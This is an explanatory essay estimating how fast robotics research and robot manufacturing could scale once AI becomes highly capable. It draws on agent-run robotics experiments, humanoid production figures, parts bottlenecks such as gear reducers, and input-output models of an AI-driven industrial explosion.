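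OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with its programs and 88% when it controlled the robot live. In at least 9 of its 25 live attempts, it used a new camera image to notice a mistake and correct it. But live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for programs. If both involved about the same amount of movement, the robot spent roughly 70% of a live attempt waiting. These waits do no harm when the task is to move a block on a table, but they would make the robot too slow to catch a slipping glass.

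The usual reply is that the large model doesn't have to control the fingers itself. It can decide what to do and leave the movement to a small, fast controller, which it can also train. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a number pad and a robot hand with 22 joints. Within two and a half hours, the hand could type more than five digits a second. It then typed the first 100 digits of π three times with one mistake in total. The model could hardly have typed that fast by choosing each keystroke itself.

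Typing on a number pad is easier than catching a glass because the pad stays still. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley that Goldberg co-wrote, reports a somewhat harder case, in which AI agents trained controllers to insert pins into holes 4 millimetres wide. The controllers chose a movement 30 times a second, while simpler software adjusted the joints 100 times a second.

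These results suggest that slow models are not a fundamental obstacle. But if AGI has to train a fast controller before it can run a robot, some robotics research is still needed, and the length of the gap depends on how fast AI can do that research.

### What AI agents already do in robotics research

Roboticists were using language models to automate parts of their research before 2026. A well-known early system, Eureka, wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score a robot's attempts during training. The language model proposed a reward function, a simulated robot trained on it, and the model revised it based on the results. Xiao and colleagues note that Eureka relied on thousands of simulated attempts a minute. Other systems wrote simulated environments or settings to help skills transfer to real robots, but they also did their trial and error in simulation.

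ENPIRE moved the trial and error to eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and an AI agent. People first help the agents build routines that put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether the attempt succeeded. The agents need only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write the judging routine. For fastening a zip tie, an agent wrote one that takes under 150 milliseconds to check from two camera angles whether the strap has gone through the head.

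After that, the agents work without people. They read research papers, change the training method, test it on the robots and copy ideas that worked at other stations. In one run on pin insertion, a few ideas produced most of the progress. One raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while some later refinements added about one point each.

The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. This measure is generous because the robot had up to eight tries to succeed. If the tries were independent, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, since the robot can respond to its last failure, and that recovering from mistakes is useful in itself.

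AI agents can also collect training data, which usually takes people many hours of teleoperation. In SEAR's simulations, Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to do each task, selected recordings of the programs' attempts, and used them to train a vision-language-action model. On 40 household tasks, the trained model succeeded 94.0% of the time and the programs 94.4%. On RoboLab, a harder set of 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, the model succeeded 47% of the time and the programs 68%.

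The main reason was a shortage of data, because RoboLab's simulator is slow and produced about a seventh as many recordings per hour. The trained model succeeded 21% of the time on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful recordings, and 94% on those with at least 300. It also rarely did better than the program it had learned from, so this method mostly passes on skills an agent already has.

Agents have begun to work on the simulators too. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent in *SimEX* (2026) builds and corrects both a robot's software tools and its simulator. The agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) ran a project on four-legged walking in simulation, with work ranging from designing rewards to fixing simulator startup problems. But accurate simulators are still hard to make. Wang and colleagues had trouble simulating their typing hand,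 which had learned entirely on the real hardware.

Agents are less reliable at designing hardware. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested eleven combinations of models and coding tools on 51 simulated robotics tasks. In one group of tasks, agents had to design a wheeled base that could carry several different robot arms and let them reach every marked point on a shelf while staying stable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall, but no model consistently made sound design decisions, especially when a choice had delayed or indirect physical effects. This is a problem for the last step of Binder's argument if today's robot bodies turn out to be inadequate.

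### When improvements do not add up

AI agents can make many improvements to a robot without making it more useful. For *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), Jiaming Wang had agents work for several weeks on a simulated household robot whose main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Over 123 rounds, the agents studied the robot's failures, rewrote its skills and installed new models. Many of their changes passed the tests, but the robot never completed the task.

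The agents made one impressive discovery. They worked out that the mustard and mayonnaise were out of view, found a model for choosing where to look, fixed a bug in it and gave the robot the ability to search. But their image-recognition models could find shelves without being able to identify "the top shelf". The agents kept adding geometric rules to try to make up for this, until the robot's skill for finding a shelf had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. Jiaming Wang thinks a stronger agent would only have added such rules faster.

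The task also had about fifteen steps, and the robot usually failed near the beginning, so the agents learned little about the later steps. If each step worked 70% of the time, the robot would reach the last step in only about one of every 150 attempts. ENPIRE's agents reduce this problem by starting many attempts just before the hardest part.

People had to repair the testing software about twice for every skill change that passed. The rules barred the agents from making these repairs, so it is unclear whether they could have. This was one long run rather than a controlled study, but it suggests that faster coding helps little when the tests are wrong.

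Similarly, in one SEAR run, Opus 5 wrote its own check for whether an object was in the right place, based on 16 attempts. The check later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Opus 5 saved it as reliable, later sessions inherited it, and the run ended with a score of 4.6%. Two runs with the same setup but without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

One AI can also benefit immediately from another's experience. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 47% on RoboLab without saved skills, 42% with its own and 61% with skills saved by Opus 5. People cannot pass on their feel for a job this quickly, because they struggle to put it into words.

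The skills still don't transfer well enough for a general-purpose robot. Opus 5's programs succeeded 88% of the time on tasks it had practised, 60% when the scene or hardware changed, and 33% on new tasks for which it had practised without instructions.

### The limit set by physical testing

However fast AI becomes, some physical tests will take as long as they do now. Let T be the time that people would need to finish the research at their present pace. Let s be the share of that time that AI cannot shorten, and let AI do the rest k times faster. The research then takes

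T × (s + (1 − s) / k).

Here s is a share of the work, whereas in the earlier formula for the gap it was the overall speed-up. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

Suppose that 30 years of research remain and k is 20. If AI cannot shorten 5% of the work, the research takes

30 × (0.05 + 0.95 / 20) ≈ 2.9 years.

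If AI cannot shorten 30% of it, the research takes

30 × (0.3 + 0.7 / 20) ≈ 10 years.

The table gives the time in years for other values, still starting from 30 years of research:

| Share AI cannot shorten (s) | Rest goes 5 times faster | Rest goes 20 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15.8 | 15 |

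When s is 0.3, making AI infinitely fast rather than 20 times faster saves only about a year. Forecasters who agree that AI will be extremely capable can therefore still disagree by many years about when robots will arrive if they disagree about s.

The value of s is less fixed than the formula suggests. More capable AI could reduce s as well as increase k, because a better researcher learns more from each test and needs fewer of them. Some tests can also run while other research continues, in which case adding the two parts overstates the total.

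### What could make s large or small

Using more robots can shorten physical testing. With eight robots instead of one, ENPIRE's agents learned to push the T-shaped block into place in about two hours instead of five. Pin insertion took about 40 minutes instead of more than 90. If k is 8, these results imply that s is between 0.3 and 0.4, so about a third of the original time behaved as if extra robots could not shorten it.

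But only part of that third was physical testing. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work, and each robot was in use for a smaller share of the time. Faster AI would shorten the summarising. The agents' use of computing also grew faster than the fleet, so larger fleets may become expensive before they stop being useful.

Simulation could reduce s much further if it were accurate enough to replace most physical tests. Xiao and colleagues gave the block-pushing task to three agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the robot's behaviour vary between attempts. Pushing a block is simpler than most manual work, so this result is evidence against simulation replacing most physical tests soon.

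Practice on a real robot can mislead an agent too. For most tasks in SEAR, an agent could stop practising after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs ended this way, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes, which a person had set up, and two succeeded in only four. During practice the agents arranged the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts at pushing the T-shaped block required turning it by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

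More physical testing would not necessarily have fixed this. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failed or partly successful attempts and found that none of the scenes was physically impossible. In three quarters of the attempts, the program stopped because of a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen, typically after one bad experience. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had decided that the arm could not reach beyond 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 56. An AI with better judgement might have avoided many of these failures with the same amount of practice, which is a reason to expect a lower s.

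Wear is harder to avoid. The robots in SEAR wore through their gripper pads during practice, and a general-purpose robot has to last for years. One company wants the wires in its robots to survive 20 million bends. At one bend a second, the test takes 231 days. Testing a hundred wires at once makes the result more certain but no faster. Bending the wire ten times a second would cut the test to 23 days, but the result would be valid only if the extra speed didn't change how the wire fails. If the wire breaks, the engineers have to change the design and restart the test.

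None of these experiments measures s for a whole research programme. They lasted from hours to weeks and mostly involved teaching existing robots particular tasks. They left out developing new hands, waiting for parts and checking that a machine lasts, where physical time probably matters most. An s of 0.05 therefore seems too low if robots need new bodies, but more plausible if they mainly need better control.

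Binder's conclusion does not depend on a low s, because he expects little research to remain. If people would need five more years to finish it, even an s of 0.3 and a k of 20 would cut that to 1.7 years. If they would need thirty, AI could cut the time to 1.7 years only by speeding up almost all of the physical testing as well.

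## Estimating how fast human-run industry can build robots

Denain and Rivière estimate how long it would take to manufacture millions of robots once a robot can do most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. They exclude planning by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). They also exclude robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

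### Output in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière start from the number of robots that industry made in 2025. The doubling times below are for yearly output and follow the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
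| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach roughly 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière think this trend is a poor guide, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Today's demand for humanoids, for use in research and marketing, is also weak evidence of future demand for robots that can work. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, with the cheapest at about $1,600. Robotic arms are a reason to expect slower growth, since they have been useful for decades and their output still takes eight years to double.

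Humanoid output kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's figure for 2025. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) had predicted that shipments would not reach 38,000 a year until 2030.

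Growth may already be slowing, though. Counterpoint Research counted about 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, or 11,000 a quarter. The rise to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, although one quarter is weak evidence. Denain and Rivière had assumed a similar slowdown, with the doubling time lengthening to nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches a rate of 200,000 a year. Starting from the third quarter's rate of about 64,000 a year, output would need to double every ten months to reach that level on time.

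Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. For 2025, Omdia put the total at just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while IDC put it at nearly 18,000 (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, TechNode reports 19,100, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count as nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 from China alone in the same period, but it did not disclose how it counted (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

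Some of the disagreement may come from counting robots at different stages. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. These differences are too small to explain a factor of two, but at recent growth rates a doubling takes only six to eight months, so the disagreement matters little to a forecast measured in years.

Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and Counterpoint's Ethan Qi told IT Home that use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage. So the 2026 figures show that manufacturers can increase output quickly from a small base, but not how quickly output would grow if every warehouse and building firm wanted a robot.

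Market forecasts for 2030 don't show this either, because they don't assume a sudden leap in ability. In April 2026, IDC forecast 510,000 shipments a year for 2030, and by October it had raised that figure to more than 750,000.

### What sudden demand did to other industries

If robots could replace most manual workers, demand for robots would rise suddenly and sharply. Denain and Rivière looked for earlier demand shocks that forced industries to make far more of a complicated product, and compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

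| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
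| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They leave out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry even with wartime funding. The drone figure of 1.32-fold growth a year is hard to believe, because at that rate makers could not have gone from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year in so short a time.

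A humanoid industry that doubles its output every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. If output were 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, three years of such growth would bring it to 9 to 34 million a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

The top of this range is doubtful. It requires output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, and no industry in the table exceeded 4.65-fold. Speeding up growth by a factor of 2.2 is probably easier for an industry that was barely growing than for one that was already more than doubling every year. At 4.65-fold a year, humanoid output would reach about 20 million.

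Denain and Rivière don't know whether wartime industries are an optimistic or a pessimistic comparison. A machine that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, so investors would put up more money. But wartime governments could order a car company to stop making cars, and a robot manufacturer can't order its suppliers to drop their other products.

### Factories and workers

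Existing robot factories can't raise output very far, so most of the growth has to come from new ones. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière conclude that a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with the usual ten to twelve. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, but Western firms can refit car plants in six to ten months.

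One estimate of how many factories the world would need is based on RoboFab, the plant where Agility makes its Digit humanoid. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 robots a year, although it now makes only about 150 to 500. If it reached 60% of its target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

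Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. The second estimate is based on battery and car factories and could be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and if the 20 plants had as many workers for their floor space, they would need nearly 800,000, though larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 would not be an obstacle in a world with billions of manual workers, especially since most of the jobs require little training and recruits can learn while the factory is being built.

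### The shortage of gears

The tightest limit in the study is a part called a reducer, a compact gearbox that sits between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's reference design needs six planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so

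3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes every reducer goes into robots, though other machines need them too. The table shows the same calculation for other parts, and how much supply would have to grow for industry to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
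|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are plentiful by comparison. But at 10 million robots a year, reducers would be only one of several shortages, and the suppliers of half a dozen parts would have to expand at the same time.

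All these limits depend on the robot's design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because there is no standard parts list and little reliable data on supply. Denain and Rivière's reference robot has simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. If much of the industry followed Tesla, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If each robot also needed three times as many of the scarcest types of reducer, the limit would fall to about 170,000 humanoids a year. Robots with simple grippers avoid this problem but can do fewer jobs.

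The supply of reducers can grow because manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low margins, with suppliers, assemblers and customers close together. Under existing plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a demand shock could raise output 10-fold to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

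### Three years after the shock

Denain and Rivière then combine these limits, supposing that the shock comes at the end of 2027. Firms spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of fast growth. By the end of 2030, they judge, humanoid production could be running at these rates:

| Humanoids a year | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
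| Over 15 million | needs unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands |

The range they call plausible is lower than the 10 to 30 million they got from wartime growth rates, because parts and buildings take time to arrive. The range they call clearly achievable needs no more reducers than suppliers already plan to make. For quadrupeds, which are simpler and start from a larger base, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year.

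The study's main weakness is that the authors reach these ranges by judgement, without a formula connecting the factory times and the reducer supply to what they call "plausible". Its main strength is that it states each limit explicitly, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, arrives at a far larger number. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that car factories could be producing about a billion humanoids a year in perhaps under five years. He compares the two products by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If half the capacity survives the conversion, then

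90 million × 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

He expects enough demand to justify this. If costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a humanoid robot from about $100,000 to about $10,000. A robot that worked around the clock for three years would then cost well under a dollar an hour to run once the AI controlling it became cheap.

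Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied with an even faster guess. He thinks industry could be making a billion humanoid robots a year about one year after superintelligence arrived, if superintelligent AIs directed every stage and governments waived the red tape.

Going from 16,000 a year to a billion takes about 16 doublings. Todd's estimate therefore needs output to double every 3.8 months and Kokotajlo's every 23 days. Waiting until output is 200,000 a year, as Denain and Rivière do, helps only a little:

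| Estimate | Doubling time from 16,000 a year | Doubling time from 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière: 7.5 million after 3 years | not applicable | 6.9 months |
| Todd: a billion after 5 years | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Kokotajlo: a billion after 1 year | 23 days | 30 days |

Todd's growth rate is not drastically higher than the Epoch study's, but his forecast needs it to last longer. If output kept doubling every 6.9 months for five years after the shock, it would reach about 83 million robots a year, or a twelfth of a billion. Converting the car industry has to supply the rest.

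Todd disagrees with Denain and Rivière about whether a car industry can become a robot industry without a new set of suppliers. Comparing cars and robots by weight ignores the difference between making a door panel and making an elbow joint. A billion humanoids a year would need 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes, and Denain and Rivière think even a 30-fold increase in three years would be at the high end. Batteries would also be scarce. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, which would give each of the billion robots 2 kilowatt-hours, enough for six or seven hours of work at the power Todd assumes, and leave none for cars. Todd acknowledges that another part could be the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing for help. He calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take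 17 years at one doubling a year.

Tesla cleared a car assembly line in Fremont, California, in 46 days to make room for building its Optimus robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. In October 2026, about half a year after the last cars left the line, the company announced that it had started production there. That is at the fast end of what Denain and Rivière expected for refitting a plant, so the building has not held up production.

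Getting parts has been harder. In a 2026 earnings call that AllMind transcribed, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens for its first cars from existing firms, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain." The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how fast Tesla can build it. Yi (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla has not published how many robots it has made.

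Musk's remark may be too pessimistic about other manufacturers. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* finds that many important humanoid components overlap with those of electric cars, which is one reason China is ahead. In September, Tesla certified three Chinese suppliers of car parts to make components for Optimus. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* judges that the suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production. A conversion therefore seems possible, but only as fast as the slowest supplier can increase production.

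Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (ETV Bharat, 2026). That is about a million a year from one plant, five times the world output that Denain and Rivière assume for that date and twice their limit on reducers. If Tesla comes close, their estimates are too low. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects a slow start and has put deliveries to customers at late 2027 because the hands, durability and AI still need work.

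Kokotajlo's guess of one year instead assumes that superintelligence is in charge. Even if people ran everything, he thought wartime urgency could raise output about tenfold a year, which would turn 10,000 robots into a billion in five years. Todd answered that wartime industry never quite kept up that rate for so long, and the Epoch figures support him, since US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year. The Epoch study excludes superintelligence, so it can't refute the one-year guess, but it does show what the AIs would have to achieve. If new factories still took six months to build, all 16 doublings would have to happen in the other six months, at eleven days each. To avoid that delay, superintelligence would have to use existing buildings or put up new ones in weeks, and do the same for every supplier.

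### How long until there are 100 million?

All of these are rates of production, while the milestone of 100 million robots is a total. To get from one to the other, take the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, 7.5 million humanoids a year, three years after the shock. They stop there, so any growth after that is an assumption. If output doubles every D years from then on, and no robot ever wears out, the further time needed to make 100 million is

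t = D × log₂(1 + 9.24 / D)

where 9.24 is 100 million divided by 7.5 million and multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. If output doubles every year, t is 3.4 years, and the total passes 100 million about 6 years after the shock. If output doubles every three years, t is 6.1 years, and the total passes 100 million about 9 years after the shock. Counting the few million robots made during the first three years brings these dates forward by only a month or two.

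The table gives the years from the shock to the hundred-millionth robot for other rates:

| Output three years after the shock | Output then doubles every year | Output then doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million a year | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| 3 million a year | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| 7.5 million a year | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 15 million a year | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A tenfold difference in output in the third year changes the estimated time by about three years if growth stays fast, and by eight if it slows. How long fast growth lasts matters at least as much as output in the first few years, which is what forecasters mostly argue about. Most estimates in the table are shorter than Timothy B. Lee's 10 to 20 years, but his estimate also includes the time needed to make a working prototype cheap and easy to repair. The Epoch study assumes that robots worth buying in huge numbers already exist on the day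 of the shock.

Wear changes these results because worn-out robots count towards the total made but not towards the number at work. Todd assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years. If output doubles every year, wear hardly matters because most robots at any given time are new, and 100 million are at work about 6.4 years after the shock. If output doubles every three years, wear delays that milestone from about 9 years after the shock to about 11, or to nearly 15 if robots last only one year.

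Because robots wear out, annual output also limits how many can be at work at once. If each lasts three years, keeping 100 million at work takes 33 million replacements a year. That is over three times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. If output stayed at 7.5 million a year, there would never be more than 22.5 million robots at work, even though the total ever made would pass 100 million after about 16 years.

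## Estimating how fast robots can build robots

Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out robots that help build robots. Once such robots are common, a shortage of workers no longer has to slow growth. Today a factory owner gains nothing from a second factory if nobody is available to work in it. Once machines do the work, the owner can spend the first factory's earnings on a second factory and the robots to staff it, then spend the earnings of both on two more.

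Binder argues that economies now take decades to double because they lack this loop. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since there would be nobody to run extra machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not.

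Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating physical growth that could follow. This growth requires a network of mines, smelters, power stations and factories that can make more of everything in the network, though no single robot has to copy itself. Humanoids would be only some of the network's machines. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to raise output before this stage, but there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, whereas robots can keep multiplying.

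### Two estimates of about a year

In their research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two rough estimates of how fast robots could multiply. For both, they assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI, and estimate how long equipment takes to produce as much value as it cost.

One estimate starts from manufacturing as a whole. American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of capital and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year, which is their sales minus what they pay for materials and services. So

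5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note gives both amounts in billions, but this must be a mistake, because all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion in Binder's data. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.

The other estimate starts from a single robot, which costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. If it replaces six people, as Forethought assumes, that is $40,000 for each of them. So

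100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the manufacturing estimate down and the robot estimate up, and get about one year for both. There are good reasons for each adjustment. The manufacturing estimate should be lower because many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, and robots could run them around the clock. The robot estimate should be higher because a robot needs a building, tools, materials and electricity to do $240,000 of work, and the supply of these has to double too.

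The note gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doublings of the robot population would take. The main text gives around a year, while the appendix concludes a few years and then returns to one year in its next calculation. The note also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. These are weak precedents, because each industry was a small part of the economy and could draw workers and materials from the rest. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

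### Payback time and doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar call these figures doubling times, but dividing cost by yearly output gives a payback time. The doubling time is shorter because of compounding. Suppose $1 million of machines can make $1 million of new machines in a year. If the owner left the new machines idle until the end of December, the stock would take a year to double. But machines finished in January can start making other machines in February, so the stock can double in less than a year.

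If the owner reinvests everything continuously and the payback time is T years, the stock grows at a rate of

g = 1 / T

and doubles in

ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 × T.

A payback time of one year therefore means a doubling time of about 8 months. The unadjusted payback estimates convert the same way, with 2.1 years becoming a doubling time of 17 months and 5 months becoming 3.5 months.

Wear and delay lengthen these times. Suppose the payback time is one year, but a third of the machines wear out each year, roughly as they would if they lasted three years. The growth rate falls from 1 to 0.67 per year, and the doubling time rises to 12.5 months. If nothing wears out but every machine takes six months to enter service, the doubling time is about 12 months. With both wear and delay, it is 18 months. The payback time is therefore a reasonable approximation of the doubling time only when wear or delay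 offsets the effect of compounding.

### What an input-output table records

Neither estimate accounts for whether the industries that supply the robot factories could grow equally fast. Binder tries to check this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series based on the US government's input-output tables. The government surveys businesses every five years about what they buy and from whom. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining the aluminium industry uses for each dollar of aluminium it sells. Other tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

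The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was off by no more than a couple of percentage points.

Binder takes the latest tables, for 2017, and replaces every worker with machines. Replacing a manual worker requires a robot body and computing, while replacing an office worker requires only computing. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 at car-industry volumes and can do $30 of work an hour around the clock, or about $263,000 a year. The robot would therefore pay for itself in six weeks.

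The economy takes much longer than six weeks to double because robots are only a small part of what it has to build. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%, while construction is 19.5% and machinery is 17.1%.

### The fastest an automated economy could grow

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and what they need to expand. In symbols,

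x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is a list of every industry's yearly output. The tables A, D and K show what each dollar of output requires in materials, in replacements for worn-out equipment, and in buildings and equipment. The growth rate is g, and nothing is left over for consumers.

This is easiest to see with one industry and invented numbers. Suppose that each $1 of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power and requires 75 cents of equipment, of which 8 cents' worth wears out during the year. That leaves 42 cents for new equipment, so the stock of equipment grows at a rate of

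0.42 ÷ 0.75 = 0.56 a year.

The calculation covers about 400 industries and also has to find the best mix of them, because extra machine tools are useless without steel. In that mix, machinery's share of output rises to 16 times its present level.

Binder's result for the whole economy is also 0.56 a year. Since this is a continuous rate, output grows by 75% over a year rather than 56%, and it doubles in

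0.69 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.24 years, or about 15 months.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries. It uses economic output as measured by statistical agencies, while Binder tracks physical output because he expects prices to change so much that GDP would become misleading.

Binder then adds several factors that would slow growth. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, in months. Each row includes the effects in the rows above it.

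| What the model includes | Today's operating hours | Factories running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 12 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference. Delays matter less than one might expect, because a factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for only about six months on average.

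Metals hardly slow growth. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, poorer ores would double or triple the equipment needed to mine copper and nickel, but mining is too small a part of the economy for this to matter much, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Fuel is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil.

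The table is probably too optimistic about fuel. It assumes that mining and drilling need twice as much equipment as they do now. Binder also tries replacing all fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030. With round-the-clock operation, doubling then takes 18 months, compared with 12 in the table, even before he adds delays and consumption. He also agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is not enough.

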